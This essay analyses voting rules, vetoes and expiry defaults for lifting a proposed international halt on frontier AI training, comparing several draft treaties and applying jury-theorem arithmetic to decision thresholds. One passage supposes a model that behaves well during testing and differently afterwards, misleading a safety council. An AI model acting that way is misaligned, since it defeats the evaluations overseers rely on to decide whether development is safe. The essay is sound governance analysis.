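# Who Decides When an International AI Halt Ends: Voting Rules, Vetoes and Delegated Authority

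## What an international AI halt is and what it means to lift one

An international AI halt is an agreement under which states stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. No such agreement exists, but several groups have drafted or outlined one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that under most proposals the restrictions are meant to end at some point, but few people have worked out how. The lifting decision is the formal decision to end the halt outright or only raise its limits.

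### How a cap on training works

A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

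A training cap is the largest amount of computation that a training run may use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Under their draft, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Companies had already exceeded the proposed cap by 2025. By the paper's figures, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The agreement would make it unlawful to train either model again from scratch, but people could keep using existing models.

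Capping computation is attractive because states can check compliance. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. The draft would allow no more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a hidden cluster of 16 running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

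The cap's weakness is that each operation yields more capability every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold annually. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would match what 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have produced at the start. An unchanged cap therefore loosens over time, which is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Finke concedes that a cap alone would not stop progress. For the same reason, whoever controls the cap may need to lower it as well as raise it.

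### Four acts that could end a halt

"Ending the halt" can mean raising the cap, suspending the treaty, terminating it, or one state withdrawing from it. These have quite different legal effects.

States can raise the cap, say from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, while the treaty stays in force and inspectors keep visiting data centres. Finke expects a series of such increases and points out that a high enough cap amounts to no cap. That seems right for training, but the duties to report and admit inspectors would remain, and the parties could still use the treaty to lower the cap again. Lifting restrictions on research is harder to reverse, because a later vote cannot make a better training method secret again once it is public.

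Suspending a treaty pauses its obligations. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which covers how states make, change and end treaties, sets the general rules. Under Article 72, parties must refrain during a suspension from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. It is hard to see how states could resume frontier training and respect that duty, since the models they trained in the meantime would still exist. A single government can also declare a suspension for itself, as Russia did with New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, after accusing the United States of non-compliance.

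Under Article 70, terminating the treaty releases all parties from further performance, so the inspections end along with the cap unless the parties agree otherwise.

When a state withdraws from a halt, the other states remain bound to one another. But a halt without one of the two leading AI powers could remain in force for a long time and do very little to restrain AI development. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

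### Who votes, and how the count works

Treaties that need regular decisions usually set up bodies to make them. A conference of the parties is the assembly of all member states, normally with one vote each, and may meet only once a year or less. An executive council is a smaller group of states that meets more often and acts between conferences. The secretariat is the permanent staff, which collects reports, prepares papers and runs meetings. It usually has no vote, though it can influence what states see before they vote.

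A council or other body set up by the treaty can lift a restriction only if the treaty gives it that power. If it does, the decision may take effect within weeks or months. Otherwise, states have to amend the treaty, and an amendment normally takes effect only after ratification, the formal consent of each state, which often requires a vote in its legislature. Two halts could therefore end years apart on the same evidence if one lets a council raise the cap and the other sets the cap in the treaty's main text.

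Agreement to lift a halt can be defined in several ways. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no participating state formally objects. Strict unanimity requires every state to vote yes. A simple majority is more than half, and a supermajority is some larger share, such as two thirds or three quarters. The number of votes needed also depends on whether the share is of all parties or only of those "present and voting", a phrase that usually excludes absent and abstaining states.

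Suppose a halt has 100 parties and 80 attend the conference, where 60 favour lifting the halt, 20 abstain and nobody objects. The proposal passes by consensus. It also passes under a two-thirds rule for states present and voting, since all 60 votes cast are in favour. It fails under a two-thirds rule for all parties, which needs 67 votes, and under unanimity, which needs all 100. Consensus and unanimity both give each state a veto, meaning that it can block the decision alone. Under consensus, a state has to attend and object openly to do so, but under strict unanimity it can block the decision simply by not attending.

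### When the treaty has no rule of its own

Drafters can write almost any of these rules into a halt. If they write none, the Vienna Convention supplies the default rules. According to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a treaty database, the convention codifies established customary law, which also applies to states that never joined it.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can be terminated as its own terms provide or, at any time, by the consent of all the parties. Article 57 allows a treaty as a whole to be suspended in the same two ways. So if 150 states join a halt that has no clause on ending it, 149 of them cannot vote to end it. Under Article 55, the halt also does not end merely because membership falls below the number that first brought it into force.

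An amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, and the old text continues to govern between that party and the others (Article 40). Amendment looks easier because the first step, adopting the text, takes only two thirds of the states present and voting at an international conference (Article 9).

This works for many subjects. Two countries can apply one tariff to each other and a different one to a third. A training run can't be split this way, because it is either above the cap or below it. Suppose 149 parties accept a rise to 10²⁵ FLOP and one refuses. An American run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would comply with the new cap but breach the old one, which would still bind the United States in relation to the state that refused. On a strict reading, one refusal therefore preserves the old limit for everybody. Article 41 lets some parties modify a treaty among themselves, but unless the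 treaty provides for such agreements, they must not affect the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. A private agreement to resume training would very likely do both. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Articles 56 and 62 give a single state only narrow grounds for leaving.

It is less clear how far this would hold back a great power. Finke assumes that violating a halt would mainly damage a state's reputation, unless the parties had built some technical means of stopping one another's chips. A government that wanted to resume and faced a single holdout might well leave the agreement or break the rule.

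### Lifting too early, lifting too late, and not deciding

A rule for lifting a halt can lead to early lifting, which ends the halt while resumption is still unsafe, or late lifting, which keeps the halt in place after resumption has become safe. Making lifting harder reduces the chance of early lifting and, other things equal, makes late lifting more likely.

Scher and colleagues worry most about lifting a halt too early. They think that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could permanently disempower humanity if its goals diverged from human ones, and that the decision to lift could not then be reversed. Lifting a halt late means going without the medicine, science and income that better AI might have brought. It may also be dangerous. They acknowledge that states inside the agreement could run covert projects, that states outside it could build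 their own, and that leaders might someday have to weigh those dangers against the danger of ending the halt.

Voters cannot directly observe whether lifting a halt is safe, so the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting one are indirect evidence of safety. Examples include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), or expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Relying on indirect evidence invites pressure from interested parties. Finke expects companies with money at stake to push to meet any stated condition, whether or not doing so serves its purpose, and notes that other actors might spend resources to keep a halt going after the danger has passed.

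States will often fail to agree, and the default rule then determines whether the halt stays in force. The halt can continue until states vote to lift it, or it can expire on a set date unless they vote to extend it. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments used that extension, and the treaty then expired without anyone having to decide that its limits were no longer needed.

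Whether a halt continues or expires by default can reverse the effect of a voting rule. Suppose 100 states vote and any decision requires three quarters of them. If the halt continues until they vote to lift it, 26 states can keep it in place, but if it expires unless they vote to extend it, 26 states can end it by voting against an extension.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. Finke also warns that, with a fixed end date, developers who expect no renewal can spend the final months preparing for a rush. In Finke's survey of nuclear, naval, biological-weapons and environmental agreements, none set criteria that would end the whole treaty once met. The relevant clauses mostly deal with expiry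 dates and with states that want to leave before the goal is met. The survey did not cover the bans on Antarctic mining and commercial whaling, for which states did specify how the ban could be lifted.

### The political position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government is party to an AI halt. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to a more limited step, a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for a slower pace and for coordination with China on safety. In a December 6 post, quoted by International Business Times in *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution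 With Its Development* (2026), Amodei backed a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" but thought one unlikely to happen and even less likely to last. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded by calling for a global framework "based on broad consensus", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). That phrase does not commit Beijing to a pause or to any voting rule. According to the same report, President Trump rejected calls for a pause on the ground that restrictions would give China an edge. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very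 small would take many years and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long.

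## Who would decide under the published proposals

Two of the published proposals have rules precise enough for a reader to count votes, and both come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later one is in the November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues. Both drafts cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP and share much of their wording, but they give the decision to lift the halt to very different bodies.

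### Majority voting in a council of fifteen

The If Anyone Builds It draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. A conference of all parties would meet at least once a year, and a technical secretariat would do the daily work under a director-general. An executive council of 15 states would make most decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) would have seats by right, and the conference would elect ten other states for two-year terms, spreading the seats across the world's regions.

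Under *Article III*, the director-general proposes a change to the cap and the council tries to reach consensus. If it has not done so after 24 hours, it votes, with one vote per member. A proposal passes with a majority of the members present and voting, and a quorum is two thirds of the council, or ten members. If only ten members attended and all of them voted, six could therefore raise the cap for every party to the treaty. If four of the ten abstained, four votes would be enough.

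The permanent members do not have the veto that they enjoy in the Security Council. In fact the ten elected members are a quorum by themselves, so on a literal reading they could meet while all five permanent members stayed away, and six of them could raise the cap against the wishes of both Washington and Beijing. It is hard to imagine either government signing this. (The drafters concede that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law.)

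The quorum also lets opponents block an increase by staying away, even when they would lose the vote. If six states attend a full meeting and vote against an increase, they lose by nine to six. If those six don't attend, the nine remaining members are too few for a quorum, and the cap stays where it is.

The director-general may also be able to block a higher cap, because the draft gives the secretariat the job of proposing new thresholds and does not mention the council starting the process itself. A majority that wanted a higher cap might first have to replace an unwilling director-general, which takes two thirds of the votes.

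Exempting one activity from the cap takes more votes than raising the cap for everyone, which looks like an oversight. Under *Article IV*, the council can vote by a two-thirds majority to let particular activities, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, exceed the cap if the director-general considers them safe. With ten members voting, exempting one medical project would take seven votes, while raising the cap for everyone would take six. A state that fell one vote short of an exemption would have a reason to ask for the general increase instead.

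### Consensus between Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that would initially have two members, the United States and China, instead of fifteen states. They reason that these two countries' participation matters most and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent. All of the council's "proactive" decisions would require consensus, so either government could block a higher cap even if every other country wanted one.

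The two rules give different results when one or both of the leading powers disagree with the other states. If all fifteen states on the first council vote and only China objects to raising the cap, the increase passes 14 to 1, but under the two-state rule China's objection would block it. If only the United States and China want to resume, the fifteen-state council rejects the increase 13 to 2, but the two-state council adopts it. The two-state rule therefore guards against early lifting only while at least one of the two prefers to wait. That may not be long, since both have AI companies that stand to gain from resumption. The two-state council can invite other parties to its sessions, where they may see sensitive information and join the debate, but they cannot vote.

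A higher cap would normally start with the Coalition Technical Body, the counterpart of the secretariat in the first draft, but the text is ambiguous about whether that body can raise the cap itself. Under Article III, it proposes changes to the council. Under Article XIV, it makes changes itself, subject to the council's veto. If Article III governs, a higher cap needs the active consent of both governments. If Article XIV governs, the higher cap takes effect unless one of them objects, so it could pass because a government was too distracted or divided to respond. Each state can block the change under either reading, but negotiators would want to settle which one is right before signing.

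The two drafts also differ on what happens if no one responds to a proposed run below the cap. In the If Anyone Builds It version, a state reports a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the agency, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site at the training facility.

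The proposal allows more states to join the council, and under consensus each new member would bring another veto. If all five permanent members of the Security Council joined, any one of them could keep the cap in place.

Neither version makes the vote depend on the state of the science. The technical staff can test models trained below the cap, and the results are supposed to inform any change in the thresholds. Scher and colleagues also list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including strong controls on misuse and proliferation as well as progress in alignment. But that list is in the report surrounding the draft treaty, and the treaty's articles on thresholds, revision and duration don't require any of those conditions to be met. The two governments could therefore raise the cap while the danger remained, for example because both had grown impatient.

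### The thirty-day emergency power

In both drafts, the director-general may change the cap immediately, without first getting the council's approval, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The director-general would naturally use this power to tighten the cap. Suppose a new training method makes models at 10²⁴ FLOP far more capable than expected, and the director-general lowers the cap to 10²³. The old cap returns after a month unless the council votes to keep the new one. In the council of fifteen, if ten members vote, five can restore the old cap by voting against the new one, because a tie is not a majority. In the council of two, one government can restore it alone.

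A single state can therefore use its veto to block a tighter cap as well as a looser one. Scher and colleagues describe their consensus rule as making the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. The rule does protect the number in the treaty, but it is less effective at limiting AI capability, which may keep rising under an unchanged cap. A state that wanted more capable AI might not need to win a vote to raise the cap, because it could veto every reduction while capability rose.

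The wording covers increases too. A director-general might argue that a covert project had made inaction dangerous and that the parties should train a stronger model to defend themselves. In the thirty days before the increase lapsed, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at half speed could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 130 times the cap, and the resulting model would still exist afterwards. In the two-state version, each government's general veto over the technical body might stop such an increase sooner, but the text is unclear on this. Negotiators could deal with both problems by confining the emergency power to reductions and letting each reduction stand until the council votes it down.

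### Raising the cap is not the same as ending the ban

Article I of both drafts forbids the parties to develop superintelligence by any means, however little computation it takes. This ban is separate from the cap, and both agreements are of unlimited duration. If a council raised the cap to 10²⁶ FLOP, larger training runs would become lawful, but developing superintelligence would remain unlawful unless the agreement were amended.

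Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and then every party must accept it. In a treaty with 150 parties, an amendment would need the support of 50 to be considered, and any one party could then block it. If the council recommends the amendment, parties that don't object within 90 days count as accepting it. A state's failure to ratify would then not block the amendment, but any state could still veto it by objecting. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree. The other parties can make recommendations, but the council doesn't have to follow them.

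Of the two designs, the one that makes it easier for a majority of states to raise the cap also makes it much harder to end the ban on superintelligence.

It is also unclear which changes count as technical and which require an amendment. Both drafts require an amendment for "fundamental revisions" of an article's purpose. Raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ FLOP in one step would probably count as one, since the cap would then restrict almost nothing, but six tenfold increases, each adopted separately as a technical change, might not. A party that objected could leave, but both drafts would require it to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

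### Agreeing on the conditions first

Finke's plan separates the question of what would count as safe enough from the question of whether the world has met that standard. The MIRI drafts leave both to a single vote. Under Finke's plan, the new organisation would spend the five-year term working out conditions that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic societal developments. The parties would then have to agree to those conditions, and the organisation would determine when developers and governments had met them.

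Finke keeps the parties' vote because an organisation acting alone might set conditions that were too lax or too strict, given how much states are likely to differ about the risk. In Finke's example, the signatories are China and the NATO members, which at NATO's present size means 33 states, and if all of them have to agree, each has a veto. Finke recognises this difficulty and suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough, but does not say which states would be in it. If the group were the United States and China, it would look much like Scher and colleagues' council.

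After a refusal, however, the halt ends unless the parties agree to the two-year extension. Finke gives no voting rule for the extension. If it also requires unanimity, a state that wants to resume can reject the conditions and then the extension, and the halt expires with no condition met. One dissenting government may therefore be able to end the halt, whereas under Scher and colleagues' rule it can keep the halt going. A cautious state that held out for stricter conditions would also risk losing the halt altogether.

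The idea of postponing the details comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in which states committed to research before committing to cuts. Finke reverses that order, putting restrictions first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did.

Past treaties offered little else to copy, since none of the eight cases in Finke's survey had criteria for ending the whole treaty. Four dealt with nuclear arms (START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons). The others were the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone agreements. START had a term of 15 years with a possible extension of five, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which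 limited warships, went furthest in giving the decision to one state. Any signatory could end it for all of them after a minimum of about 14 years by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave that notice. A similar clause in an AI halt would let the least patient party end it for everyone.

Conditions for ending a halt can also create vetoes that are not in the voting rules. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored AI project might have to exist before the restrictions end. Finke points out that if such a condition required a particular state to take part, that state would have considerable influence over keeping the agreement in force. It could prolong the agreement by declining to join. A condition requiring a period without serious AI incidents has a related weakness, since anyone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident.

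### Handing the decision to an agency

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft from the AI company Conjecture, settles much less. It has the same starting cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The parties would review the cap in Geneva at least once a year, mainly in the expectation that it would have to come down as methods improved. The draft has no voting rule for these meetings.

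Under Miotti's treaty, an international agency would have the power to lift the cap, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. The agency could lift the cap on "compelling evidence" that "they", apparently the agency itself, could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. It would also research how to control powerful AI, so it would be judging the success of its own programme. If the negotiations failed, nobody would have the power to lift the cap, and the general law of treaties would apply, under which a single party's refusal can preserve the old limit. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, so there could be two potential holdouts at the start and another each time a state joined.

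*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty relying on a network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes would oversee audits of developers above a computing threshold and could pause development if the audits found unacceptable risks. The decision to resume would presumably also follow from an audit.

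### Resuming through negotiation

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario offered mainly as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to *A short summary of AI 2040: Plan A*, countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily pauses new training runs. After "a long period of negotiations", training resumes under a regime called total research transparency, in which frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

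Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise from then on, at the same rate and at the same time. Other states take part as observers with hardly any vote. A second pause follows in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most gifted humans, so that AI systems at that level can work on alignment before anyone builds something smarter.

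The plan includes resumption from the start, partly because the writers doubt that a full pause would last. The summary quotes them as saying that even a well-implemented pause "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race. They would rather resume early under good conditions than late under bad ones. Scher and colleagues also think their agreement might fail, but they try instead to make it last as long as necessary.

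Plan A has no voting rule, but it includes an example of a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. More generally, a practice ends up banned everywhere if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The passage does not explain how to measure clout.

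During the first pause in the scenario, training stays off until governments agree to resume it. The default then changes, and a new method under the ceiling is lawful unless governments agree to ban it. A government that could once prevent resumption by withholding its consent now needs another government's consent to stop a new method.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that none of this amounts to a decision procedure. Under Plan A, each side would build new data centres where its rival could easily attack or seize them, so that either could destroy much of the other's AI industry if the deal broke down. The critic argues that governments would want to know how they would settle disagreements without such destruction before they accepted this arrangement. The critic doubts that the gap is an accident, because two parties have no one to break a tie and neither is likely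 to give third countries the casting vote.

In a reply on the same page, one of Plan A's writers said the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still considered transparency with case-by-case bargaining an improvement on the status quo. That seems a fair defence of the deal once it exists, but it does less to explain why a government would sign. A government entering the first pause cannot know what it will take to get out.

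### Conditions without a decider

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold, but it does not name anyone to decide whether they do. The Statement is a public appeal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The conditions, as quoted in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, are a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build the technology safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

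Whether the conditions for ending a halt have been met could depend heavily on who judges them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at all tasks would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If that figure fell to 15%, it would still be unclear whether there was a broad consensus on safety. Somebody has to choose the survey question, which experts to ask and what share of them must agree. Measuring public support raises the same problem. A worldwide poll would give people in India and China together more than a third of the weight, while separate national polls could produce a different answer, and so a different date for resuming, in each country.

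Some supporters did not see the appeal as a halt. The Decoder quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, as calling it not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that view, there might be no general decision to lift a halt, but someone would still have to judge whether particular developers had done enough. The institute's 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, after which companies that had agreed to it could have resumed without anyone having to find that it was safe.

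### The rules side by side

For the proposals with a training cap, the table treats raising the cap as the lifting decision.

| Proposal | Who proposes | What is enough | Who can block | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Director-general | Majority of council members present and voting, with 10 of 15 as a quorum | Half of those voting, or six members who stay away | The cap stays |
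| Scher and colleagues | Technical body | Consent of the United States and China or, on one reading, no veto from either | Either government | The cap stays, unless the technical body has already changed it |
| Finke | New organisation drafts the conditions | The parties agree to the conditions and the organisation finds them met | Any party, unless the treaty names a smaller group | The halt ends after five years |
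| Miotti | Future agency | The agency has "compelling evidence" of safety | No rule given | The cap stays |
| AI Futures Project | The United States and China, through negotiation | Agreement between them | Either government, in practice | The first pause continues for as long as the deal holds |
| Superintelligence Statement | Nobody named | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | No rule given | The ban continues |

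## How large a majority should be required to resume

The published proposals range from requiring six votes in a council of fifteen to requiring every party to agree. Voting theory offers a way to choose between these thresholds if one treats each vote as evidence about whether resuming is safe.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, took this approach in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right 78% of the time, and a majority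 vote among fifteen is right 95% of the time.

Condorcet's result concerns only how often the group is right. Someone who thinks lifting the halt too early is far worse than lifting it too late would accept more mistakes overall in exchange for fewer of the dangerous kind, and so would want a threshold above one half. The greater the difference in harm, the higher the threshold they would want.

### A formula for the threshold

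Let n be the number of voters and k the number who vote "safe". Let p be the probability that a voter judges correctly, and s the probability, before anyone votes, that resuming is safe. Let R be how many times worse it is to lift the halt too early than too late.

Before the vote, the odds that resumption is safe are s/(1 − s). Each "safe" vote multiplies those odds by p/(1 − p), and each "unsafe" vote divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel, so only the lead of "safe" over "unsafe" matters. That lead is k − (n − k), or 2k − n, and the odds after the vote are

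s/(1 − s) × [p/(1 − p)]^(2k − n).

Lifting is worth the risk when these odds are at least R. Taking logarithms gives the rule: lift when

2k − n ≥ ln[R(1 − s)/s] / ln[p/(1 − p)].

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved a more general version in which voters may differ in skill. The best rule then gives more weight to more skilled voters, which is one possible argument for unequal votes. If voters are equally skilled, the theorem reduces to the formula above.

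Suppose a council has 15 members who are each right 70% of the time, and resumption is as likely to be safe as not. If R is 100, "safe" must lead by at least about 5.4 votes. The lead among 15 votes is always an odd number, so the council needs a lead of seven, or 11 votes to 4. If R is 1,000, it needs 12 votes for "safe".

If R is a million, the formula gives a threshold of 16 votes, but the council has only 15. Even a unanimous vote would raise the odds of safety to only about 331,000 to one, short of the required million to one. According to Nitzan and Paroush, when the stakes and the prior odds outweigh anything the advisers could report, the decision-maker should act without consulting them, which here means keeping the halt. Better evidence before the vote could lower the threshold. If the parties first met conditions of the kind Finke proposes, and doing so raised s from 50% to 99%,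 13 votes would be enough with R still at a million.

### What each threshold costs

The table shows both error rates for the same council. The last column gives the values of R for which each threshold is best, again assuming even prior odds.

| "Safe" votes needed, out of 15 | Chance of lifting if resumption is unsafe | Chance of keeping the halt if resumption is safe | Best when R is between |
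|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 5% | 0.4 and 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 28% | 13 and 69 |
| 11 | 0.07% | 48% | 69 and 377 |
| 12 | 0.009% | 70% | 377 and 2,050 |
| 15 | 0.0000014% | 99.5% | 61,000 and 331,000 |

Raising the threshold from 8 votes to 11 cuts the chance of early lifting by a factor of about 75, but the council then misses almost half of the occasions when it could safely resume. The higher threshold is still better at R = 100. If one late lifting counts as one unit of loss, the expected loss falls from 2.5 units to 0.28. Requiring unanimity raises it to 0.50, almost exactly the loss from never lifting the halt.

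The formula sets a required lead rather than a required share. By this measure, a vote of 9 to 2 with four abstentions is as strong as a vote of 11 to 4, yet it would fail under a treaty rule that required 11 votes. If 150 states voted, R = 100 would require only 78 of them, or 52%, to vote in favour. That is hard to believe because 150 governments do not make 150 independent judgements.

Some of the proposed rules require only a small lead, and therefore little evidence that resuming is safe. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China must both agree, so the lead is two. Six votes to four in the fifteen-member council is also a lead of two. With voters who are right 70% of the time, either result raises the odds of safety from even to 5.4 to one. That is weak evidence given the drafters' view that a mistake could permanently disempower humanity. They could reply that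 governments with large technical staffs would be right more than 70% of the time, but at R = 100 each of the two governments would have to be right about 91% of the time for their agreement to justify lifting the halt. A better reply is that R is much smaller for a small increase in the cap than for ending the halt.

### Weaker voters and cautious ones

The threshold depends heavily on how accurate governments would be, which nobody knows. If each voter is right 90% of the time, nine votes out of 15 suffice at R = 100. At 60%, the council needs 14 votes, and when a halt was safe to lift, it would fail to lift it 99.5% of the time. At 55%, even a unanimous vote raises the odds that lifting is safe to only about 20 to one, so no vote could justify lifting. If voters are wrong more often than right, their votes for "safe" are evidence of danger.

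The calculation also assumes that voters recognise safety and danger equally well. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the best rule for a more general setting. The assumption matters here because governments may already be cautious when they vote. Suppose each government votes "safe" half the time when resumption is safe and 10% of the time when it is unsafe. A "safe" vote is then stronger evidence than an "unsafe" vote. At R = 100, seven "safe" votes out of 15, less than a majority, would be enough to resume.

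A high threshold can therefore count the same caution twice, once in each government's decision and again in the voting rule. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing on the exact question governments will vote on. If the question is whether resumption is more likely safe than not, the threshold should be high. It should be lower if the question is whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the risk, because governments will already have weighed the consequences when deciding how to vote.

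### When every voter reads the same report

Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot can stop voters from influencing each other, but their votes will still be correlated if they share evidence, concepts or methods. Under the MIRI drafts, misleading results from the technical staff's tests of models would mislead the whole council.

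Suppose that in one unsafe case out of twenty, the tests wrongly indicate that resuming is safe, perhaps because a model behaves well during testing and differently afterwards. In those cases, each member votes "safe" 70% of the time, just as if resuming were safe. The chance of lifting the halt too early with an 11-vote threshold then rises about 40-fold, from 0.07% to 2.6%.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because any pattern of votes possible in a safe world will also appear in that one unsafe case out of twenty. Even a unanimous vote therefore cannot raise the odds of safety above 20 to one. At R = 100, no vote would be enough, even with another hundred states on the council. The parties would do better to pay for a second set of tests, run by different people using different methods.

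A deeper problem, according to the encyclopedia, is that independence and competence are each plausible on their own but seldom together. Votes are independent only if the shared evidence is held fixed. People may be right more often than wrong across all questions, but when the evidence held fixed is misleading, most voters will be wrong. This undermines Condorcet's conclusion that very large groups are practically infallible, though larger groups may still do better than smaller ones.

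### States that vote their interests

Nitzan and Paroush assume either one decision-maker with advisers or a group whose members share the same goals, but states with AI companies have different goals from states that fear falling behind them.

Suppose five of the 15 members would vote to resume whatever the evidence. A threshold of 11 then requires only six of the other ten votes, and the chance of lifting the halt early rises to 4.7%, close to what a simple majority of honest voters would produce. A threshold of 13 would correct for this, since it requires eight of the ten votes that depend on the evidence. But if the five would always vote to keep the halt, the other ten could not supply 11 votes, and the halt would never end. Equal numbers of committed states on the two sides cancel out, so with three on each side, 11 remains the right threshold.

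The parties would need at least a rough idea of whether the committed states favor continuing the halt or ending it, and those states could change their positions during the halt. A country whose companies are behind might insist on keeping the halt until they catch up, and then support ending it. Some states might also sell their votes, and the price of a vote rises when the rule makes it indispensable.

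### Why unanimity can backfire

Voters who all want the right outcome may still vote against their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). A juror's vote matters only when it changes the result. If conviction must be unanimous, this happens only when every other juror has voted to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may then reason that the others can't all be wrong, and vote to convict as well.

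The same logic applies to a council that must agree unanimously to lift a halt. Take 15 members who are each right 70% of the time, with R = 100 and even prior odds. A member whose own evidence points to danger can affect the outcome only if the other 14 vote "safe". If those 14 reported their evidence honestly, the odds of safety would be about 61,000 to one even after counting the member's own evidence, so it makes sense to vote "safe". But if everyone reasons this way, the votes carry less information. In equilibrium, members with evidence of danger vote "safe" about 35% of the time, which makes them indifferent between the two votes.

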